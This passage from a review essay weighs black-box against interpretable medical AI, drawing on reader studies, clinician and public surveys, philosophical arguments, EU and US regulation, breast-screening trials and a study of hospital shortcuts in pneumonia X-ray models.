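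The researchers invited 13 people to the reader study, and eight finished. They included a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several specialties, but no EEG experts. After some basic training, each classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with AI and once without. The researchers randomly split them into two groups, one starting with AI and the other without. The researchers had chosen recordings on which the experts largely agreed, in equal numbers from each class.

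| Participant | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (not a doctor) | 41% | 80% | Without AI |
| 2 (not a doctor) | 40% | 64% | Without AI |
| 3 | 47% | 65% | Without AI |
| 4 (doctor) | 48% | 82% | With AI |
| 5 (doctor) | 48% | 75% | Without AI |
| 6 (doctor) | 44% | 59% | With AI |
| 7 (doctor) | 56% | 67% | With AI |
| 8 (doctor) | 52% | 79% | Without AI |
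| **Average** | **47%** | **71%** | |

Everyone did better with the AI, and practice explains little of the improvement. The gain averaged 27 points for those who started without AI and 20 points for those who started with it, even though the second group had already practised by the time they worked unaided. Participants also took longer over each decision with the AI, 32 seconds instead of 25, and agreed with one another more often.

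The 24-point gain is good evidence that accurate advice helps non-experts with a difficult task, but the study can't show how much of the gain, if any, came from interpretability. Beside each recording, the screen displayed one similar prototype and a bar chart of the model's six probabilities. Anyone who ignored the prototype and picked the tallest bar would have been exactly as accurate as the model. No group saw only the bar chart, and none received advice from a black box.

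Two participants' comments suggest that the bar chart may have mattered more than the prototypes. One said it was "useful to have the probabilities", while another thought the AI was worst at finding a comparable EEG. These are single remarks from a small group, but they suggest that the prototypes were not always convincing. The published averages also combine results for right and wrong advice, so we can't tell from them whether anyone used the prototype to catch an error.

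Two more groups would have improved the design. Comparing the full display with a group shown only the bar chart would measure what the prototype adds. Comparing it with a group shown SPaRCNet's predictions would measure the effect of replacing a black box. SPaRCNet was almost ideal for this because the two models were about equally accurate. No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have made this second comparison for any medical task, so Rudin's claim that people will catch more mistakes if they can see how a model works is still largely untested in medicine.

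### What clinicians say they want

*Data over dialogue* (2025) points out that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. If so, developers have a reason to build the interpretable one even if it doesn't improve decisions, because patients can't benefit from an accurate model that nobody uses.

However, clinicians rarely put interpretability first when researchers ask them open questions. For *From resistance to reliance*, Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 radiologists in the Netherlands and Switzerland who had all worked with AI. All 18 said that saving time mattered to whether they would use a tool, 17 named accuracy and reliability, and 16 were influenced by the reputation of the institution behind it. Nine mentioned transparency, by which they meant both who had built the tool and how it reached its conclusions. Many compared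 AI to an MRI scanner, which they don't understand in every detail but understand well enough to notice when something goes wrong.

*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) similarly found that clinicians were more interested in overall performance and regulatory approval than in technical detail. They had trouble reading LIME plots that the data scientists considered simple. Swedish breast radiologists were keener on explanation. *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening* (Högberg, Larsson and Lång, 2024) reports a 2021 survey in which 25 of 47 said they would trust AI assessments to a high or somewhat high degree, and many wanted more information to help them judge. But fewer than half of the 105 radiologists invited replied, and those with strong views may have been more likely to do so.

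The way researchers ask the question probably explains part of the difference. Few people turn down more information when it is offered with no drawback. The interviews made the drawback more visible, and two radiologists said they would not use even a very accurate tool if it slowed them down much.

### What patients and the public say they want

Members of the public weighed accuracy against explanation more directly in two 18-member citizens' juries in England, which Sabine van der Veer and colleagues reported on in 2021. The jurors heard evidence and then considered hypothetical AI systems, some more accurate and others easier to explain. They favoured accuracy for medical decisions but gave explanation at least as much weight for decisions outside medicine, such as recruitment.

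A Danish survey from the same year, by Thomas Ploug and colleagues, had different results. When choosing between imagined hospital systems, respondents cared most that a doctor kept final responsibility, and next about whether the system was explainable. The juries are better evidence of what people think after reflection, because jurors had time to hear from experts and discuss the issue, while survey respondents gave quick answers to short descriptions. But the 36 jurors were too few to represent a country.

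The juries also assumed a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, because the researchers had built one into the systems. Their verdict applies to a model like Mirai, which is more accurate than its interpretable counterpart. It does not count against an interpretable model for patient records that is as accurate as the black box, because choosing that model would give patients both accuracy and interpretability.

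### Stated trust and actual behaviour

Two small studies recorded clinicians' opinions and their decisions side by side, and the two did not match.

Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026), in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, worked with ten experienced radiologists from eight British institutions. Each radiologist staged three lung cancers by recording the size of the tumour and how far it had spread. They gave their own answer, then saw a mock AI recommendation, then an explanation of it, and could change their answer after each step. The explanation was a heat map for one case, a plot of features for another and a decision tree for the third. For each radiologist, the researchers altered one recommendation to create a disagreement.

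The radiologists said they would be more likely to adopt a system with any of these explanations than a black box. On a five-point scale where 3 meant no difference, the median ratings were 5 for the heat map, 4.5 for the feature plot and 4 for the decision tree. Six of them ranked the heat map first, although only the decision tree showed the whole decision process. In about 30 readings, only one radiologist changed a staging after seeing an explanation.

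This doesn't prove that the explanations were useless, because a radiologist who had already rejected a bad recommendation had nothing left to change, and there were only ten altered recommendations to reject. The evidence that the explanations were useful is also weak. Baskerville and colleagues tested the usefulness ratings against the lowest point on the scale, so almost any answer other than "not useful" counted in the explanations' favour.

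In the other study, explanations reduced trust. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024) asked 20 Dutch radiologists to assess lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer, on seven CT scans. The radiologists assessed each scan without the AI and then saw its findings, including how likely each nodule was to be malignant. Half also saw each nodule's diameter, solidity, margin and location.

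Trust fell significantly in the group that saw the features but did not change significantly in the other group. Some radiologists had noticed that the AI gave different predictions for nodules with similar features and wondered why. Yet the two groups were about equally likely to change their assessments. Across all 140 assessments, radiologists changed the number of nodules in 27, the estimated chance of cancer in 32 and the follow-up advice in 12. The share of assessments with correct follow-up advice rose from 67% to 71%.

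Ewals and colleagues suggest that the loss of trust may have been appropriate, since the model could well have been inconsistent. But two radiologists, not the model, had written the list of features, and the participants didn't know this. The pixels may have contained a difference that justified treating two similar-looking nodules differently. The participants judged the model by an explanation that had nothing to do with how it worked, and an unfaithful heat map creates the same risk in a real product.

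### Whether explanations produce warranted trust

Explanations often raise trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* found this in four of seven imaging studies. But higher trust is warranted only if it comes with a wider gap between how often clinicians accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

Senoner and colleagues' result probably reflects a wider gap between radiologists' acceptance of right and wrong advice, on a task where they could check the highlighted spot themselves. In the experiment with 220 physicians, boxes made physicians more likely to accept right advice but also quicker to agree with wrong advice. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, the maps might have widened the gap a little, but clinicians still did far worse than with no AI whenever the model was biased.

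Clinicians may also trust an explanation because it agrees with them. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that, when a clinician and the AI had reached the same diagnosis, trust was slightly higher if they had also given similar reasons. The correlation was only 0.087, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in trust. Agreement would be a poor basis for trust in any case, because a clinician and a model can give the same mistaken reason.

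So the premise that explanation produces warranted trust is too general to accept. It seems most plausible when an explanation points to something the clinician can verify quickly and independently, and least plausible when the clinician has to infer from the explanation that the model is faulty. Interpretable models might make such faults easier to detect, since their explanations can be exact, but clinicians would still have to notice them, and Jabbour and colleagues' participants missed faults that were on the screen.

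Hiding predictions that are likely to be wrong is one way to reduce over-reliance without explanations. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment in which 259 clinicians made treatment decisions with no AI, with all of a model's predictions, or with some potentially harmful predictions withheld. Withholding them reduced the harm from over-reliance overall but led to more false negatives, perhaps because clinicians took the absence of a prediction as reassurance. The researchers chose which predictions to hide using the patients' known diagnoses, which no hospital would have in advance, though they added some random errors to make this more realistic. A working system would have to estimate when its predictions were likely to be wrong, and in *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* the model gave 97% confidence to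 both a correct prediction and a false alarm.

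## Whether testing can replace understanding, and what regulators require

Doctors often miss a model's faults even when shown an explanation, so a hospital might do better to ignore explanations and ask for proof that the model works. Medicine already judges most treatments this way. Applying the same standard to AI doesn't require explanations to be faithful or useful, but tests must find the dangerous faults that someone who understood the model would have seen.

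### London's argument for accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for this view in 2019. He starts with Aristotle's observation that people with experience but no theory often get better results than people with theory alone. For example, a healer who knows only that chicken is healthy can help a patient, while one who knows that lean meat is healthy but not which meats are lean can't.

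Structural engineers know that a bridge will stand and can calculate why. London argues that doctors often know that a treatment works without knowing the reason. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and after half a century of using lithium to stabilise mood they are still unsure why it helps.

Treatments based on convincing theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, hoping to protect them. These people developed more lung cancer than the control group, and more of them died.

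London concludes that demanding an explanation can distract from the evidence that matters. If a hospital chooses the less accurate of two models, some patients will have a missed diagnosis or an unnecessary test. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes and disputes the claim that, unless something makes up for that harm, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice".

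The word "blanket" limits the claim. London gives no reason to reject an interpretable model that is as accurate as the black box, as is usually the case with patient records. The argument applies when the interpretable model is less accurate, as with AsymMirai, which finds fewer cancers than Mirai.

London blames the asthma problem on how doctors would have used the pneumonia model. Its predictions were right for patients who got the usual care, and could have helped doctors find other patients who needed more care. But nobody had shown that doctors could safely use it to decide whom to send home. London proposes approving each model for specific decisions, as regulators approve a drug for specific conditions, and discouraging every other use until someone has tested it.

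This is a good principle, but the asthma case shows how hard it is to follow. The original project aimed to choose which patients to send home, and the model had a high AUC on past patients. A trial in which doctors followed the model's advice could have exposed the problem, but only by sending home people with asthma who needed intensive care. The researchers found the problem by reading a rule, which put no one at risk.

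London asks developers for much more than a good AUC. They should test a model on data from varied settings and look for the conditions in which it fails. They should then compare it with standard care in a prospective trial that measures outcomes patients care about, and keep auditing it afterwards.

### Reliability as a reason to believe

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, try to explain why good results justify belief in a model nobody can follow. They first object to transparency, by which they mean using a second program to make the model interpretable. If such a program draws a heat map to explain a skin cancer network, the doctor needs a reason to believe that the map describes the network. If the second program is also too complex to follow, the doctor has two black boxes instead of one.

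Rudin would agree with this objection to post-hoc explanations. But it doesn't apply to CURB65, which needs no second program to explain it. Durán and Jongsma respond to inherently interpretable models mainly by asking whether building them would "defeat the purpose of having AI altogether". For patient records it clearly wouldn't, since an additive model can match boosted trees on thousands of variables.

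Their own account, computational reliabilism, compares two probabilities:

P(next results are trustworthy | the process is reliable) > P(next results are trustworthy | the process is unreliable but has been lucky)

Their example is a system that calculates doses of chemotherapy. If two such systems have each got 20 doses right, one through a sound method and the other by luck, a doctor has reason to trust only the first with the next patient. The 20 doses look the same in both cases, so the doctor needs other evidence. Durán and Jongsma take four indicators of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

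- **Verification and validation:** developers compare the system's output with known solutions and with real data.
- **Robustness analysis:** they check whether a result depends on some arbitrary feature of the model.
- **Track record:** they look at where similar systems have succeeded and failed.
- **Expert knowledge:** specialists judge the system and its results.

Durán and Jongsma would add transparency as an indicator of reliability. They also point out that reliability depends on the institution. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommends cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and at a hospital in Copenhagen.

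Grote objects that the formal definition is very easy to meet. If the old model is right 50% of the time and the new one 55%, the new one could count as reliable. The four indicators also set no minimum for accuracy or robustness. Durán (2025) has since extended the account to machine learning, with indicators that cover how people specify, code, use and maintain an algorithm. A hospital could use these indicators to decide what to ask a vendor, but it would still have to decide which answers were good enough.

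Even a justified belief in an algorithm's prediction doesn't settle how to treat the patient. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that predicts a dangerous infection in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and some of the babies would never become ill. Both groups could accept the prediction and say they were putting safety first.

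In their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) accept the distinction between belief and action but doubt that it is always clear in medicine. Software can easily blur it. If a model displays "high risk" instead of "12%", somebody has already chosen a cut-off and so decided how many false alarms are worth one extra detection. Accuracy tests can't show whether the patient would have made the same choice.

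Van Royen and colleagues argue in *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2026) that people find it hard not to read an explanation as a statement about causes. A doctor may then trust a model because its explanation fits what the doctor already believed, or reject a sound model because its explanation doesn't. A reviewer could easily have made the second mistake with the simulated kidney model.

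Van Royen and colleagues would base trust in a model on validation studies and impact studies. A validation study compares the model's predictions with what happened to patients. Only an impact study can show whether anyone benefits, because it compares care with the model to care without it. The researchers want impact studies to cover the decisions that doctors and patients make together.

### Where the comparison with drugs holds

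Besides aspirin and lithium, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard list other treatments cited in this debate, including penicillin, paracetamol, some antidepressants and electroconvulsive therapy. If doctors may use these treatments because trials support them, banning every model that nobody can explain looks like a double standard.

As Grote explains, evidence-based medicine ranks randomised trials above knowledge of biological mechanisms, because a mechanism is only indirect evidence that a treatment works. An explanation of a model is similarly indirect evidence that its predictions are right.

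In a drug trial, researchers give the drug to some patients and not others, and measure what happens to both groups. Most tests of medical AI only compare a model's output with diagnoses already on file, which is closer to a laboratory study of a drug than to a trial. Holding medical AI to the same standard as drugs would therefore keep many black boxes out of hospitals until somebody had studied how using them affects patients.

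Drugs and AI models also differ in ways that a trial wouldn't remove. An aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, while a network's input depends on the scanner, its settings and the way staff position the patient. Grote argues that drug trial results carry over to ordinary practice better than AI trial results, because a model can fail at another hospital in the same city. The model itself may also change. One commercial breast-screening product recalled a substantially different share of women after an update, and its users had to reset the cut-off.

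Véliz and colleagues add that the mechanism of aspirin is a fact of nature, whereas people decide how algorithms work. A hospital can therefore ask a developer for a more interpretable model.

An unchanged drug can also stop working, as penicillin did against many infections when bacteria evolved. And developers can freeze a model so that it doesn't keep learning after approval. But the scanners, patients and treatments can still change, so a model needs repeated testing in a way that a headache tablet does not.

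Mistakes are also harder to notice. Someone who takes aspirin for a headache knows within hours whether it helped. A woman who gets a low estimate of her five-year risk of cancer may not find out for years that a better model would have flagged her.

Defenders of black boxes also compare them with MRI scanners. Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors can be responsible for using a scanner without fully understanding it, because they know enough to stay in control. This is true, but engineers understand how the scanner works, and trained staff operate it and can recognise many of its typical faults. Perhaps no expert can explain why a deep network gave a particular answer. At the least, the comparison suggests that hospitals should not only check a model's test results but also train people to use it and to recognise the cases it handles badly.

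### When a black box might be acceptable

Prince and Savulescu (2025), in *When is black-box AI justifiable to use in healthcare?*, seek a middle position. They hold that accuracy and reliability are the only conditions every medical black box must meet, but that these alone will probably not be enough. The other considerations are how serious the decision is, whether the model is biased, how much people are involved, the context, and whether anyone can explain the result. In a January 2026 summary, they add patient consent and regulatory oversight.

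One of Prince and Savulescu's imagined cases is a woman who has had pelvic pain for ten years. A black box suggests a treatment that substantially reduces pain in 70% of patients, though nobody can say why. Her doctor prefers a treatment that can be explained but has a 50% chance of working. Prince and Savulescu would tell her about the missing explanation and let her choose. This case for allowing the black box is persuasive because clinical trials have measured what happens to people who follow its advice, and she will know if her pain gets better.

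Prince and Savulescu's second case is weaker. A black-box model predicts that a woman has a 70% chance of a heart attack within three months and recommends beta blockers. Her doctor looks for a justification and finds it in her jaw pain, swollen ankles and wheezing. Prince and Savulescu think this reasoning can make the decision justifiable even though nobody knows how the model reached it.

But a doctor who has just seen "70%" will look for reasons to agree, and many patients' notes contain some. In the chest X-ray experiments, physicians often accepted wrong advice even when they could see the evidence. Wheezing should also make the doctor hesitate, since beta blockers can narrow the airways of people with asthma. The doctor's check protects the patient only if the doctor also looks seriously for reasons to refuse.

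Prince and Savulescu weigh their considerations case by case, so two hospitals could reach opposite decisions from the same facts. Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2026), in *When is it safe to introduce an AI system into healthcare?*, offer a step-by-step procedure for introducing black boxes, partly because interpretable models may be impossible for generative AI. Prince and Savulescu do agree with Rudin that, between two otherwise equal algorithms, the one whose results people can explain is the better choice.

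### The reply from Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard don't want to ban black boxes either, but they give three reasons against always putting accuracy first, which they call a lethal prejudice of its own.

Clinicians want different things from AI. In one study, some pathologists wanted a system to be as accurate as possible, while others only wanted it to point out suspicious areas for them to judge. For the second group, seeing why the system had picked an area might matter more than a small gain in accuracy. Clinicians may also refuse to use a system they can't understand.

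A less accurate interpretable model could lead to more correct decisions than a black box if doctors were more willing to use it. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time alone, a black box 90% and an interpretable model 87%, and that doctors adopt the model's answer whenever they use it. They will be right 85% of the time if they use the black box for half of their patients, and just over 86% of the time if they use the interpretable model for nine patients in ten. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue that developers would then have a reason to build the interpretable model even if the doctors' preference for it was a prejudice.

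Doctors probably do not behave like this. The radiologists interviewed in the Netherlands and Switzerland mentioned accuracy and saving time much more often than transparency. If doctors did reject a better model out of prejudice, a hospital could try to persuade them with local test results.

Their second reason is stronger. A more accurate model doesn't necessarily make patients healthier, because people have to interpret its output and act on it. Users may reject an algorithm's good advice after seeing it make a small mistake, and this seems to be more common when they think the algorithm is opaque. They may also misunderstand probabilities or see patterns in noise.

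In their joint statement *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), five radiology societies advise buyers to ask how often a tool will make mistakes, how likely staff are to notice each kind of mistake, how likely they are to correct it, and what will happen to the patient if they don't. The table applies the first three questions to 1,000 scans, using invented numbers and assuming that doctors never overrule a correct answer.

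| | Model's mistakes | Share that doctors correct | Mistakes that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 80 | 20% | 64 |
| Interpretable model, if it helps a little | 100 | 30% | 70 |
| Interpretable model, if it helps a lot | 100 | 40% | 60 |

The interpretable model is safer only if doctors correct more than 36% of its mistakes. That is possible, but the EEG reader study couldn't show whether a readable design helps people catch errors. London could also accept this whole argument, having asked for trials that measure patients' outcomes. The disagreement is about what to do before anyone has run such a trial, when London would presume in favour of the more accurate model and Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard would make no general presumption.

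Their third reason, which they mention only briefly, is Rudin's doubt that there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. It answers London's argument wherever an interpretable model is equally accurate, but not in a case like Mirai's.

### What tests can miss

Anyone who trusts a model based on testing alone needs good tests. In June 2026, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues argued in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong* that the tests usually aren't good. They blame the methods researchers use to build and evaluate models, and make six main complaints.

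One problem with testing is that the labels treated as correct answers are often wrong. They come from experts, who disagree with each other. If a single radiologist labelled the test images and got 10% of them wrong, a perfect model would appear to be only 90% accurate, and a model that had learned to copy the radiologist's mistakes would score higher. Cabitza and colleagues recommend using several experts and recording where they disagree instead of keeping only one label per case.

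They also criticise the reliance on AUC, which averages over every possible cut-off, including many that no doctor would use. They prefer measures such as net benefit:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × p / (1 − p)

Here n is the number of patients and p is the cut-off. With a cut-off of 10%, each false positive counts one-ninth as much as a true positive. ADNEX, the model for ovarian tumours, had 414 true positives and 164 false positives among 894 women, so its net benefit was 0.443. Operating on all 894 women would have had a net benefit of 0.428. The difference is equivalent to finding about 14 more cancers per 1,000 women with no extra unnecessary surgery. It can't be calculated from the model's AUC of 0.91.

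Other measures depend on how common the disease is among the people tested. If a model has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and 20% of patients have the disease, 69% of its positive results are correct. In a screening programme where 1% have the disease, only 8% of positive results are correct. A developer could truthfully report the first figure, but a screening programme that relied on it would be badly misled.

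Critics also complain that researchers report results without margins of error, rarely test models properly on independent data, and ignore how performance declines as medicine changes. Cabitza and colleagues want leading journals to refuse studies that lack external validation on a large enough dataset.

Their paper is an editorial and doesn't count how many models have each fault, so "almost all" in the title is more a provocation than a finding. The faults also affect studies of interpretable models. The test of IAIA-BL, for example, used only 78 images. But bad tests weaken the case for trusting tests alone the most, because a hospital that does so has no other way to judge a model.

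Even a careful test can miss a fault that nobody thought to look for. Suppose a network finds 90% of collapsed lungs when the patient already has a chest drain but only 60% when there is no drain. The test includes 400 patients with a collapsed lung, 20 of them without a drain. The network finds 342 of the 380 with drains and 12 of the 20 without, or 354 in total. A network without the fault would find about 360, but chance could easily shift that by ten, so the overall result looks fine despite the fault.

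If the testers look at the 20 patients separately, they will find a sensitivity of 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 36% to 81%. That is clearly worse than 90%, even in such a small group. But they will make this comparison only if somebody suspects that drains matter. A heat map, a readable model or a doctor's hunch could raise that suspicion, and a test could then confirm it. Understanding a model can therefore help people decide what to test, even if they think that only test results should determine whether to use it.

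### What the law requires

No law in the European Union or the United States requires medical AI to be inherently interpretable. The EU law that comes closest is the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and classifies many medical devices that use AI as high-risk. Three of its articles are relevant to black-box models.

| Article of the AI Act | What it provides | Does it cover medical devices? |
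|---|---|---|
| 13, transparency | Providers must make a system transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it properly, with instructions on its performance and limits | Yes, if high-risk |
| 14, human oversight | People must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to over-reliance and override its output | Yes, if high-risk |
| 86, explanation | People affected by certain decisions can ask what part an AI system played in them | No |

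The first two don't apply yet. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk obligations until 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices and other regulated products. Until then, manufacturers still have to meet the EU's older medical device rules, which require a clinical evaluation.

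Article 13 will probably allow black boxes, because a user with good instructions and calibration data can interpret "82% likelihood of malignancy" without knowing how the network produced the number. Article 14 relies heavily on the person overseeing the model. The experiments on biased models suggest that clinicians who are free to overrule a model often don't, so a hospital could comply with Article 14 and still have a serious problem with over-reliance.

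Prince and Savulescu describe Article 86 as giving a right to people subject to a black-box decision, but according to the imaging review, it doesn't apply to medical devices. The accounts differ because the article covers a separate list of high-risk uses. That list includes systems for sorting emergency patients by urgency, so the right could matter in some hospitals. Even there, it concerns the AI system's role in the decision and doesn't require anyone to explain how the network works internally.

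The EU's data protection law requires transparency for certain kinds of automated decision, whereas in most hospitals a doctor makes the final decision. Gastounioti and Kontos took the law to require a "right to explanation", but the imaging review warns against reading it as a universal right to a technical explanation.

In the United States, whether a health professional can review the basis for software's advice mainly affects whether the FDA regulates the software as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act excludes some decision-support software from this regulation, but only if a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so doesn't have to rely mainly on them. In its guidance, the FDA has asked developers for a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation.

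A program that recommends a drug from a patient's record, and shows which published guideline it applied, could qualify if it met the other conditions. Software that analyses a medical image can't, even if it shows how it reached its result. The law therefore gives developers a reason to make software readable for some uses of patient records, but not in radiology, where most of the black boxes are. An opaque imaging product can still reach the market if the FDA accepts the evidence that it is safe and effective.

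The FDA has also published nonbinding principles with the Canadian and British regulators. In 2021, the regulators encouraged developers to report performance in different groups of patients, describe the training data and monitor products in use. In 2024, they asked developers to communicate a product's purpose, limitations and performance, and to describe how the model works "where appropriate".

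Australia may be stricter. Prince and Savulescu report that its regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, defines black-box AI as insufficiently transparent and therefore refuses to approve it for healthcare. Taken literally, that would exclude almost every deep network that reads scans. Yet the Australian and New Zealand college of radiologists co-wrote the five societies' 2024 statement, which treats black boxes as products that hospitals can buy and monitor. The rule may only require manufacturers to give the regulator enough evidence to assess a product, which a well-tested network could satisfy. Prince and Savulescu read it as a ban and think it is excessive.

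### Stronger evidence for less readable models

The 2024 statement contains the most practical proposal for combining testing with understanding. Brady and colleagues say that developers may have to provide stronger evidence of a model's performance if people can't easily understand or explain it. This could include data from outside hospitals or several centres, and a prospective evaluation in a setting similar to where doctors will use the model. They would also ask for more evidence for more independent systems, so a tool that acts without a radiologist would need a longer record than one that only advises.

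This makes sense because people can find some of a readable model's faults by inspecting it. A doctor can see that CURB65 doesn't use the type of scanner, but only testing can show whether a network does. But the societies wrote "may be required" and gave no numbers. A regulator who adopted the idea would have to decide how many hospitals or patients the testing should include to make up for a model nobody can read.

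The societies also advise each hospital to test an approved product on its own data before using it, and again whenever the software or equipment changes. They describe two simple ways to monitor it afterwards. A hospital can track how often the model reports each finding from month to month and investigate sudden changes, or it can keep a fixed set of difficult cases and regularly run them through the model. The fixed set would reveal a change in the software but not a change in the patients, so a hospital would be wise to do both.

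Few hospitals seem to either understand their AI models or test them. Brady and colleagues cite a survey in which a large majority of respondents did not regularly check the accuracy of their AI tools. A hospital that neither understands its model nor tests it has no good reason to trust it, even if a regulator cleared it for sale.

None of these rules requires a manufacturer to report how accurate an interpretable model would have been on the same task, which Rudin's weaker proposal would require. A regulator can therefore approve a black box as safe and effective without learning whether an interpretable model would have been as accurate.

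## What black boxes have done for and to patients

The strongest evidence that black-box AI has benefited patients comes from breast screening, where it has helped radiologists find more cancers. The evidence of harm is less direct. Most of it concerns models that were much less accurate in new hospitals than their developers had reported, and few researchers have followed what happened to the patients.

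### More cancers found at screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI. The AI was a commercial deep network that gave each examination a risk score. According to Lund University, the score determined whether one radiologist or two read the images, and the software marked suspicious findings for them to check.

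*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the main results. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screenings, or within two years after a woman's last one. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
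| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |

Out of 1,000 women with breast cancer, screening would find 805 with AI and 738 without it, a difference in sensitivity of 6.7 percentage points. Specificity was the same. About 15 in every 1,000 healthy women had a false alarm in either group, so the extra detections did not come from recalling more healthy women. Sensitivity was higher with AI for invasive cancers, the more dangerous kind, but not for cancers that had yet to spread into the surrounding tissue.

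AI also cut radiologists' screen reading by 44%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. If two radiologists read each woman's mammogram, that would reduce the readings for 1,000 women from 2,000 to about 1,120. Breast radiologists are in short supply, so this would have been a benefit even if the AI had found no extra cancers.

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but this could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 35% to a rise of 18%. Gommers and colleagues aimed to rule out a rise of 20% or more, and narrowly did.

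The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the other. The published rates imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it. If all 80 or so extra cancers would otherwise have been diagnosed within two years, the AI group should have had about 80 fewer interval cancers, but it had only about 11 fewer. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have been diagnosed later, and some might never have caused any harm. Early detection can still save lives, but we don't yet know how many of these women would live longer because of it.

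Results from Germany are similar. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) covers 463,094 women at 12 sites. With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. But the radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways the researchers could not fully correct for. The Swedish trial is stronger evidence because it avoids this problem.

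When AI finds more cancers, it sometimes also raises more false alarms. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) compares an AI system working alone with the first human reader on 115,973 cases from five screening services. The AI detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women and the human 7.54, but the AI would have recalled 65 women per 1,000 and the human 55. That is about eight extra false alarms for every two extra cancers detected.

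All three studies compared AI with radiologists who worked without it. None included an interpretable model, so the Swedish result is a good reason to use AI in screening but not a reason to prefer a black box. An interpretable model might have achieved all of the gain, part of it or none. AsymMirai is less accurate than Mirai, which suggests that an interpretable model would lose some of the gain, though those two models estimate future risk and do not help radiologists read scans. A trial with a third group, whose radiologists used an interpretable model, could settle this. Until then, a screening programme that removed its black box without a replacement ready would lose all 67 detections.

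### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Shortcuts often come from the way people assemble the training data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the NIH and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only about 1% of the others.

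A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH together had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two places, but 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

The higher figure was misleading even for the hospitals it came from. When Zech and colleagues tested the same network on each separately, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The combined figure was higher because about 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, while about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. Given one patient with pneumonia and one without, a model could therefore usually pick the one with pneumonia just by recognising the hospital. Ranking the patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

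Zech and colleagues trained another network only to recognise which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Heat maps showed that the network used the metal tokens in the frame, but it didn't need them. When the researchers divided each image into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 regions in the average NIH image. Covering the token and retraining the network would therefore not have removed the shortcut.

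To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause, the researchers built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but changed how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and the NIH | AUC at those two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
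| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the rates moved apart, the network looked better at the hospitals that supplied its training data and did worse in Indiana. The Indiana figures are uncertain by almost 0.1 in either direction because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. Still, the pattern is hard to explain any other way.

A hospital that trains a model only on its own patients can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their images apart without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the type of scanner was a clue to the diagnosis. The researchers learned about the scanners only after looking through the images by hand.

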